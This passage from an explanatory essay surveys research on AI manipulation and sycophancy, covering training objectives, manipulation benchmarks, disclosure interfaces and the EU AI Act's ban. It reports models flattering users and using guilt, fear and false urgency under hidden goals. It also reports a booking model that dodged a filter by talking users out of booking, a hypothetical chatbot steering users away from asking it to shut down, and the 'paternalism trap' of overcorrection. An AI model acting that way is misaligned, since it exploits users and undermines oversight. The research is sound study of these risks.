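In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which traces how sycophancy arises, cites the incident. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold towards users.

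When the testers instructed the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all eight. But in seven of them, failures of the opposite kind became significantly more common, and about half of the new failures were severe. *FIGS* calls this the "paternalism trap". The testers changed only an instruction and not the models' training, so the result only suggests what a training penalty on sycophancy might do. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) adds that a model can become less reliable if developers suppress the user's influence on it without preserving its ability to change its answer for good reasons. A user who corrects a model's arithmetic should be able to change its answer, but a penalty on agreeing with users doesn't distinguish accepting a correction from flattery.

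### Penalising tactics that bypass reason

A developer who accepts the bypass account could keep the users' ratings and subtract a penalty whenever a reply bypasses the user's reason. The penalty would require a *classifier*, a model that sorts replies into categories, trained to recognise guilt trips, invented deadlines and similar tactics.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition that such a classifier might apply. They call a language agent's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, as a result of any of these causes:

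- The communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person was under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it said.

The definition combines the bypass and mistake accounts and adds pressure, so it covers open nagging. It doesn't require intent. An agent benefits when it does better on its own objective, which the developers can usually measure. But if the objective is the user's approval, every reply that pleases the user benefits the agent, so requiring a benefit excludes very little. Developers would also have to measure the benefit before subtracting the penalty for manipulation, because a large enough penalty would otherwise cancel the benefit and the reply would no longer count as manipulative.

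Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It covers graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that depend on a brief false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about such influence even when it does some good. That is sensible for monitoring a system, but training a chatbot against the same definition would teach it to avoid moving stories and vivid descriptions of lung cancer.

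A narrower classifier misses some harmful behaviour, and Williams and colleagues found that training can reinforce what it misses. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

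In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Ms Jackson's doctor did much the same with his true statistic. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

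### Ignoring effects that run through the mind

Developers could also stop the system from earning anything by changing the user's mind, and then they wouldn't need a list of tactics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worked out how to do this with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A simple diagram for a chatbot looks like this:

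```
             ┌────────→  service provided  ────┐
   reply  ───┤                                 ├──→  score
             └───  ✕  →  state of mind  ───────┘
```

The reply affects the score both by providing a service, such as accurate figures about the friend's company, and by changing the user's state of mind, for instance by making them excited. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its score. The cross marks the arrow that Farquhar and colleagues would cut. In their full model, which covers many time steps, they also cut arrows from the rest of the world to the state of mind, because the agent could otherwise influence it indirectly.

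The reply still affects the user, so developers make the cut in how they calculate the score. They choose a default action ā, such as a neutral reply, and work out Z_ā, the state of mind the user would have been in after it. The *path-specific objective* is U(a, Z_ā), the score for the actual reply a combined with that default state of mind.

In the job example, suppose 0.6 of the pushing reply's 0.9 comes from the user's excitement, and 0.1 of the informing reply's 0.7 comes from the user's relief at getting a clear answer. With the user's state of mind fixed at its default, the pushing reply scores 0.3 and the informing reply scores 0.6, so training favours the informing reply.

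Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. A path-specific agent calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so it sees no value in the short way and takes the long way for 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them.

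The method suits what Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate* parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. A good reward for these is hard to write down, and deliberate action can easily damage them. But removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it.

In a simulation, Farquhar and colleagues tested a system that recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the system's accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat, though, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users more of the same topics. A system could therefore draw a user into an obsession even if it had no incentive to do so.

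Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. Developers remove an incentive by limiting the system so that it can't affect people, and hide it by training the system as if it didn't affect people when it still does. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive, so they need a credible estimate of what the user would have thought after the default reply. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't establish this over more than one time step, though a simulation can. They suggest simulating a policy the developers trust, using a rule for how minds usually change, or assuming that the user's state of mind stays as it began.

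The main problem for the bypass account is that good explanations also work through the mind. If the user's beliefs count as delicate, a chatbot gets no reward for correcting a false one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find this fault in an earlier proposal, causal indifference, which they describe as a kind of path-specific objective. Causal indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence people's instructions, but gives it no incentive to inform people properly before they give them.

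Developers could add a reward for the user's understanding. As Armstrong warned in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, that would reward the system for aiming at a particular state of mind. It would also train the system to score well on the developers' measure of understanding. If that measure were a quiz, the system could raise the user's marks by drilling the user in the answers.

Developers would also have to decide which facts matter. Armstrong (2017), *Understanding the important facts*, describes an earlier design that rewards an AI for improving people's understanding of a great many variables, most of them unimportant. Under that design, people might learn all about the air pressure in Antarctica without learning whether anyone was still free.

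The diagram would need two arrows into the state of mind to capture the bypass account, one for influence that gives the user reasons to assess and one for influence that bypasses their judgement. Developers could then cut only the second arrow. But nobody knows how to draw that diagram. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables among the obstacles to using their method, because it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. A diagram that separated the two arrows correctly would be a large part of the missing specification.

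### Permission as a training rule

On the consent account, developers should let a system push a user only if the user has agreed to it, and they should not reward the system for getting that agreement. If they did, the system would learn to do whatever gets users to say yes, much as the timeshare salesman used wine and compliments.

Even so, the system gains from the user's agreement. Suppose that pushing scores 0.9 if the user has agreed to it, and that after a refusal the system can still give the informing reply, which scores 0.7. If the user agrees with probability p, a system that asks first scores 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) on average. This is above 0.7 whenever p is above zero, and it rises with p, so training favours asking often and persuasively. Developers would have to remove the advantage, perhaps by calculating the score as if the user had refused, but then a runner who really wanted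 a pushy coach would never get one.

Carey and Everitt study permission in its simplest form, an instruction to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or open a new window after they do. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

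- It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It ensures that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever they can expect to be better off with one, given the information they have.
- It is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

Without the vigilance condition, an obedient system could stay on by keeping the person ignorant. The caution condition stops it from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that any system meeting all three conditions benefits the person on average, or at least does no harm. But they acknowledge that such a system could still manipulate people about other things if it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would not shut it down, because they would be better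 off overall. On the consent account, the system has still exploited them, because agreeing to let it keep running isn't agreeing to everything it does.

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat users. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would stop a model from correcting a user who believed a dangerous mixture of medicines was safe. OpenAI's summary of the Model Spec describes the aim differently, as "avoiding steering users with an agenda" so that users can make their own best decisions. A model can follow that rule and still change someone's mind with evidence.

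According to the same summary, users and developers (businesses that build products on the model) can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets for everyone. On the consent account, only users can waive protection for their own minds. A rule against steering would therefore have to be one that developers can't override. Otherwise, a shop could allow its chatbot to steer customers.

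*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains Anthropic's rules and describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. The document plays a large part in their training, and mostly explains why the models should act in certain ways instead of listing rules. But training requires a score, so people or other models have to judge whether replies follow the document. Training then optimises for those judgements, and a reply that only looks respectful to the grader will score as well as one that is respectful.

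A grader could apply a disclosure test, which forbids a system from influencing a user in any way it couldn't openly describe to them. This is close to Korsgaard's test, and it would catch the invented Friday deadline, which stops working once the chatbot admits to inventing it. It would not catch flattery that works just as well on people who know about it, as defaults did in the nudge experiments. If developers instead reward actual disclosure, they have to specify how clear it must be. Otherwise, a system trained to push users could meet the requirement with a sentence nobody reads, like the terms of service Lena accepted.

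### Approval and the do-nothing baseline

The endorsement account seems the easiest to turn into an objective, since developers already train models on people's approval. But the objective needs the approval of an idealised judge, and the ratings come from users whom the system is influencing. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone outside the conversation could evaluate the system's reply instead. This evaluator resembles the judge in the job example, provided that the reply doesn't influence them too.

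*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that is tasked with satisfying human preferences but can also change them. The post predicts that the AI would get people to adopt whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. It suggests that if small changes to the AI's objective would greatly change people's final values, the AI is probably shaping those values. This test would detect an AI that turned people into fanatics for a particular goal, because a slightly different objective would have produced fanatics for a different goal. But it would miss an AI that turned people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because many different objectives would produce the same yes-men.

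Another option, proposed by Harms, is to judge the system by what the person would have wanted if the system had done nothing. This at least prevents the system from creating the approval it is judged by. The simplest version treats any change from the person's starting point as harm, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that people change anyway and that many changes, such as learning from the news, are good. A better version estimates how the person would have changed without the system. But if the person would have drifted into a cult on their own, a system that could have talked them out of it is judged by what they would have wanted as a cult member.

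Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the most systematic treatment of these choices. In the usual mathematical model of a decision-maker, one fixed reward function scores everything that happens. They replace it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. They define a system as influencing the person if it changes how likely θ is to take each possible course, compared with a system that always does nothing.

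In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that shows him a conspiracy theory at each of H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1), which is 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. So a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although Bob would have hated the idea at the start.

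Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It ignores what earlier selves thought of the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences or lead to a life the person hates |
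| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping them develop better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | It often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay, and the system is less capable |
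| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | It often allows nothing except inaction |

Ordinary training on people's ratings comes closest to final reward, since people rate a reply after reading it. Under that objective, a system scores higher by converting Bob, even in a single step, because only the converted Bob rates the reply. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's wishes is a privileged reward, and so is any other version of the endorsement account that relies on one idealised judge.

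Initial reward depends only on the person's original preferences, so a system gains nothing by making the person easier to please. Initial reward therefore looks like the safest objective, but the system can still have a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages him to become one. He finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because his original self would have approved. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first asks what he wants, it will keep him one, even if he later begins to have doubts.

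Carroll and colleagues add that the same numbers could describe good influence. Suppose the conspiracy theories are poems, and Bob is the pupil who found poetry ridiculous. He scores the first poem at −100 and later ones at +100, and most of us would be glad that his teacher persisted. An objective that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike. To separate them, it would need information about how the change happened, such as whether the teacher let the pupil argue back. Someone would also have to decide which ways of changing a person are acceptable.

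ParetoUD is meant to avoid that decision. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires every version of the person to expect at least as good a result from the system as from its doing nothing. Formally, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every version θ the person could reach, where EU is expected total reward, π is the system's policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the objective picks one for which no other such policy would be better for some versions of the person without being worse for others. This resembles the earlier suggestion to condemn an influence only if the judge would reject it under every acceptable way of reflecting, except that here an objection from one version is enough to rule out a policy.

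The natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone. The same rule would stop a teacher from teaching poetry to the pupil who finds it ridiculous. Carroll and colleagues accept that their objective is very conservative, and suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its developers should ask whether to build it. A chatbot could still do some useful things under this rule. For example, if the user with the job offer had forgotten to subtract tax from the new salary, the chatbot could point this out, because every version of that user would presumably want to know.

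## The accounts as criteria for evaluating AI systems

An *evaluation criterion* is a test that developers apply to a system without training the system to pass it. Such a test can be useful even if it misses one exploitative reply in a thousand, because training does not push the system toward the replies the test misses. This protection is limited, though, because developers who keep revising a system until it passes are in effect training it on the test.

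Evaluators need evidence they can observe, such as a transcript or answers to a questionnaire, and raters who usually reach the same verdict on the same evidence. They also need to know how often a test raises a false alarm, especially if exploitation is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is exploitative, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it will flag 90 exploitative ones and 999 others, so about 92% of its flags will be false alarms.

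Raw agreement between raters can mislead too. Two raters who each flag a tenth of all replies at random will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which the raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The random raters get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

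### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include. Each is hard to measure.

| Feature | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | The system may never learn to act on the incentive |
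| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will serve an objective | The planning may be hidden inside the model |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Asking people about an influence may lead them to say they noticed it |
| Harm | The person would have been better off if the system had not acted | Someone has to decide what "better off" means |

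An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can learn manipulative behavior from novels and internet text without being rewarded for it. Incentives are still worth examining before a system is released, because Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn.

To test for intent, evaluators could change the situation so that a system's usual behaviour no longer influences people, and see whether the system finds another way. Williams and colleagues trained a booking model that learned another way to influence people once a filter blocked its lies. This test doesn't require evaluators to inspect the system's internal states, but it shows only that the influence is systematic.

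Covertness is harder to define because people can be ignorant of so many things. They may not know how a recommender ranks videos, how its makers trained it, or that it exists. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same kind of ignorance matters in every context. They do think manipulation probably requires some covertness, since someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Open nagging fits neither description, because the parent objects to it but can still refuse the phone. Coercion, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, leaves a person only one acceptable choice.

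These features also match different accounts. Covertness matters most on the bypass and consent accounts, while intent matters most on Noggle's 1996 version of the mistake account. Harm can be used for the endorsement account only if the person's own informed verdict decides what counts as harm. An evaluator who combines all four features in a single score will struggle to say which account the score supports.

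### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They add that it produces what Noggle calls a "faulty mental state", so their definition combines the bypass and mistake accounts. They distinguish *process harm*, the use of such methods, from *outcome harm*, any resulting change that damages the person's interests.

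They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each study covered one of three subjects:

- In public policy, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give up part of their bonus as a donation.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice.
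- In health, they compared two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in a particular direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

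To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The tested model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

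They measured success with odds ratios. In finance, for example, 316 people strengthened their original view after talking to the model told to manipulate, and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20 and an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
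|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Strengthened view | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Reversed view | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Reversed view | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | Manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Petition or request for advice | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
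| Money | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but made no significant difference to any outcome. It helped significantly in only a few comparisons in other subjects, such as strengthening views in finance and reversing them in health. Success in one subject didn't predict success in another, and Indian participants usually responded differently from British and American ones. So an evaluator can't use the number of tactics to predict how many minds a model will change, or assume that a result from Britain holds in India.

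Some tactics may have backfired. Participants who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who received attacks on an out-group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

Counting tactics assumes the bypass or mistake account, because certain moves count as bad whether or not they work. Measuring success doesn't assume any account of exploitation. Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy, since someone may have changed their mind because of a good argument. It is also unclear whether a participant who moved to the riskier fund was worse off. On the consent account, every conversation with the model is suspect, even those without any tactics, because the participants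 had not agreed to talk to an adviser with a hidden goal. Many didn't seem to notice the goal. In the policy conversations where the model had only the goal, participants gave an average of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that it had offered a balanced and objective perspective.

The automated rater's *precision*, the share of its flags that were correct, was 93% on clear examples that experts had labelled. Precision fell to 70% on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the rater had flagged, when the researchers compared its flags with the judgement of two ordinary people. Experts then labelled a small sample of these hard cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.15 with the automated rater and −0.046 with the ordinary raters. The rater can therefore recognise a blatant guilt trip, but human judges agree too little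 on borderline cases to give it a
 clear standard to match.

### Fifteen tactics and a simulated user

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what researchers may do to participants. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to play the user. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, consumer advice and life planning. The researchers ran each scenario with 13 models, producing 13,000 four-turn conversations.

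The benchmark covers 15 tactics in three groups:

| Group | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Information | Fabrication, faking authority, doubling down, denying facts, obfuscation, and blaming the user's outlook for outside problems |
| Emotion | Agreeing with known errors, flattery and excessive empathy, false urgency, creating dependence, and emotional blackmail |
| Strategy | Bluffing, conceding a minor point as bait, pretending to share the user's aims, and feigning neutrality or weakness |

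GPT-4o scored each tactic from 0 to 10, so a conversation could score up to 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was one of the most capable models in the test, which suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. No model doubled down or denied facts. The most common tactics were flattery, pretending to share the user's aims and feigning neutrality.

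The benchmark gave each model a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and required it to write down its strategy before each reply. The scores therefore measure how a model pursues such a target, not whether it manipulates people unprompted.

Yue and colleagues define manipulation as influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation, but their scoring also relies on the influencer's own standards, as Noggle's 1996 account does. The rater reads the model's written strategy as well as its replies, and counts agreeing with a user's mistake as a tactic when the strategy shows that the model had identified the mistake. This makes Noggle's account easier to apply, provided that the written strategy reflects how the model produced its reply. Like the sincere fanatic, a model that sincerely misinformed people would pass this part of the test.

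The instructions to the rater make false alarms likely. They say that one extra sentence of empathy or a seemingly neutral suggestion can be manipulation, and warn against giving a zero lightly. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective, respect the user's autonomy and avoid steering. Its scores for emotional blackmail and creating dependence fell by 1.03 and 1.41 points, but its scores for obfuscation and feigned neutrality rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model's wording had only become more cautious. If so, the rater mistook an attempt to avoid influencing the user for manipulation.

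To check the automated rater, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people working independently on each. They used the scale very differently, and some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while the automated scores mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers rescaled everyone's scores to the same average and spread, the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.459. That is far better than chance, but either set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. Rescaling also removes any disagreement about how much manipulation there was overall, so the correlation doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. Yue and colleagues give no figure for how well the human raters agreed with one another.

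The benchmark also scores the simulated user's resistance from 0 to 1. Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance scores (a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario). Since the same rater produced both scores from the same conversation, some of this correlation may reflect the rater's overall impression. The resistance score also falls when the user's way of understanding the problem changes, which makes the user's initial understanding the standard. A user who corrected a misunderstanding about a pension could therefore get a lower score.

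### Telling people about the tactics

Another approach is to reveal an influence while it is happening and see how much of its effect remains. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface for this purpose in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. After the third reply, the interface warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it labels replies as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

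They tested the interface on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. Participants without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjusting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

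This is close to a practical version of Korsgaard's test, which asks whether an influence would still be possible if the person knew about it. Defaults largely passed that test in the nudge experiments, but most of this chatbot's influence disappeared. The interface therefore suits the consent account and the version of the bypass account that requires influence to be hidden. But it didn't give participants a real chance to refuse, since they had to send at least seven messages whatever they thought of the chatbot.

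We can't tell from the experiment whether people became better at recognising manipulation or only more suspicious. Everyone talked to the manipulative chatbot, so nobody saw warnings attached to honest advice. If a false warning about an honest adviser also reduced its influence by 78%, the interface would make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Adding a group that received such warnings would show which change occurred.

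The labels also relied on information that a real manipulator wouldn't provide. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but two of the researchers reached a kappa of only 0.352 to 0.486 when they labelled 100 replies independently. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106, hardly better than chance. So we have good evidence that accurate disclosure reduces this kind of influence, but no reliable way to produce the disclosure.

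Few people who knew about the tactics objected to them. Participants with the interface carried on without resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%, and more often disputed its reasoning or asked for something more specific. An evaluator who relied on user complaints to detect manipulation would miss most of it, even among users who had just read a warning.

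### Regret and judgement after debriefing

An endorsement measure has to ask people what they think of an influence once they are in a better position to judge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they would like to spend on its platform next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They admit that a company may dislike the answers, and that it is debatable whether we can compare the judgements of a person's earlier and later selves.

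At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers debriefed everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who had not had the interface. Many of these people were learning about the manipulation for the first time. The endorsement account predicts this result if people reject an influence when they learn where it came from.

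But even after the debriefing, when everyone knew the chatbot's aim, people who had used the interface still rated the advice lower, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Either the unexposed influence or the earlier warnings had a lasting effect that the debriefing did not remove. In both cases, an informed verdict depends partly on what happened before the person was informed. The researchers also didn't ask participants to rate their original belief again after the debriefing, so we don't know how far those beliefs changed back.

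Outside the laboratory, people sometimes return to a chatbot and say they regret taking its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The study is close to the endorsement account because the researchers insist that each person must discover their own values, but the condition about inaccurate beliefs belongs to the mistake account.

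The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, tells a user whether they are a good person, or writes every message in a user's courtship. Anthropic describes the severe level as influence so extensive that a person's autonomous judgement is "fundamentally compromised". The most common type of severe potential was for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

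The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user sending a message Claude wrote and later saying "it wasn't me". They found distorted actions in roughly 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) and distorted beliefs in roughly 720 (0.048%). They found no cases of distorted value judgement.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot. The zero in particular may be misleading, because someone whose values have changed may see nothing to regret, like Beth after her brainwashing. Regret is therefore a better sign of influence that failed to win the person over than of influence that succeeded completely.

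Classification errors could also make the figures too high. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a rater who is one level off can still confuse a moderate case with a severe one. If a classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe, these errors alone would outnumber the severe cases the researchers found for distorted beliefs.

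People can also feel regret when no one has exploited them. A person may regret following honest advice because a sound investment lost money. To allow for this, evaluators would need to compare how often people regret decisions they made after talking to the chatbot with how often they regret those made after talking to a careful adviser.

Even so, regret is a better guide than immediate approval. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Evaluators who relied on those ratings would have preferred the conversations that Sharma and colleagues were most worried about.

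### The European ban on manipulative AI

Regulators have to decide what counts as manipulation even though philosophers disagree about it. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using manipulative AI systems when several conditions are all met.

| Condition | What the Act requires | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Bypass account, especially hidden influence |
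| Impaired decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision | Bypass account, as damage to reasoning |
| Changed decision | People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | A counterfactual about behaviour |
| Significant harm | The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others | Harm |

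According to the Act's preamble, the condition about technique covers even techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so it might cover a chatbot that wears someone down by openly nagging them. The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but the next condition is met by either an aim or an effect, and under the preamble a company need not have intended the significant harm.

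The requirement of an impaired decision would exclude a frank health warning, and it resembles Hanna's view that manipulation makes deliberation worse. The word "appreciably" also excludes trivial effects, such as a slightly flattering greeting.

The changed-decision condition is counterfactual, because it compares what people did with what they would have done otherwise. It differs from the endorsement account, which depends on whether they would approve of the influence. Good advice meets the changed-decision condition whenever someone follows it, which is why the Act also requires that the decision be impaired. Together, the two conditions exclude sound advice, even when it changes a decision, and trickery that has no effect on what people decide.

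Experiments can establish the counterfactual for groups but not for individuals. In the finance study, 62% of people reversed their view when the goal-only model opposed it, compared with 35% of those who read opposing cards. This is good evidence that the model changed some decisions that the cards would not have, but it doesn't identify the people who made them.

The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. If a clinic's AI receptionist invented a deadline to get a patient to a heart scan he needed, the deception could meet every other condition and still be allowed under this article. An AI-written version of the bank message is deceptive and changes what people do, but a court might have to decide whether losing $500 is significant for that victim. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test for it. They use small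 changes in belief and behaviour instead, and argue that evaluators should also look for manipulative tactics before a model is released.

Consent plays only a minor role in the ban. The preamble says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that follows medical standards. It gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of what those standards require. An AI therapist that treated a consenting patient by hypnosis might therefore be lawful, even though hypnosis works below the level of conscious reasoning.

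### The average consumer

The AI Act's language about impaired and changed decisions comes almost word for word from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions draw on this directive to explain what it means to materially distort behaviour. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

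Under the directive, courts usually ask how a practice would affect the *average consumer*, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a practice is aimed at a particular group, such as children, courts consider an average member of that group. Judges have to use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react, and they may take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The directive's preamble states that this is not a statistical test.

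The average consumer is therefore a standard set by convention. Lawmakers did not derive it from studies of brains or surveys of shoppers, and they could have assumed a more careful or more gullible consumer. The more careful the law assumes consumers to be, the fewer advertisements count as misleading.

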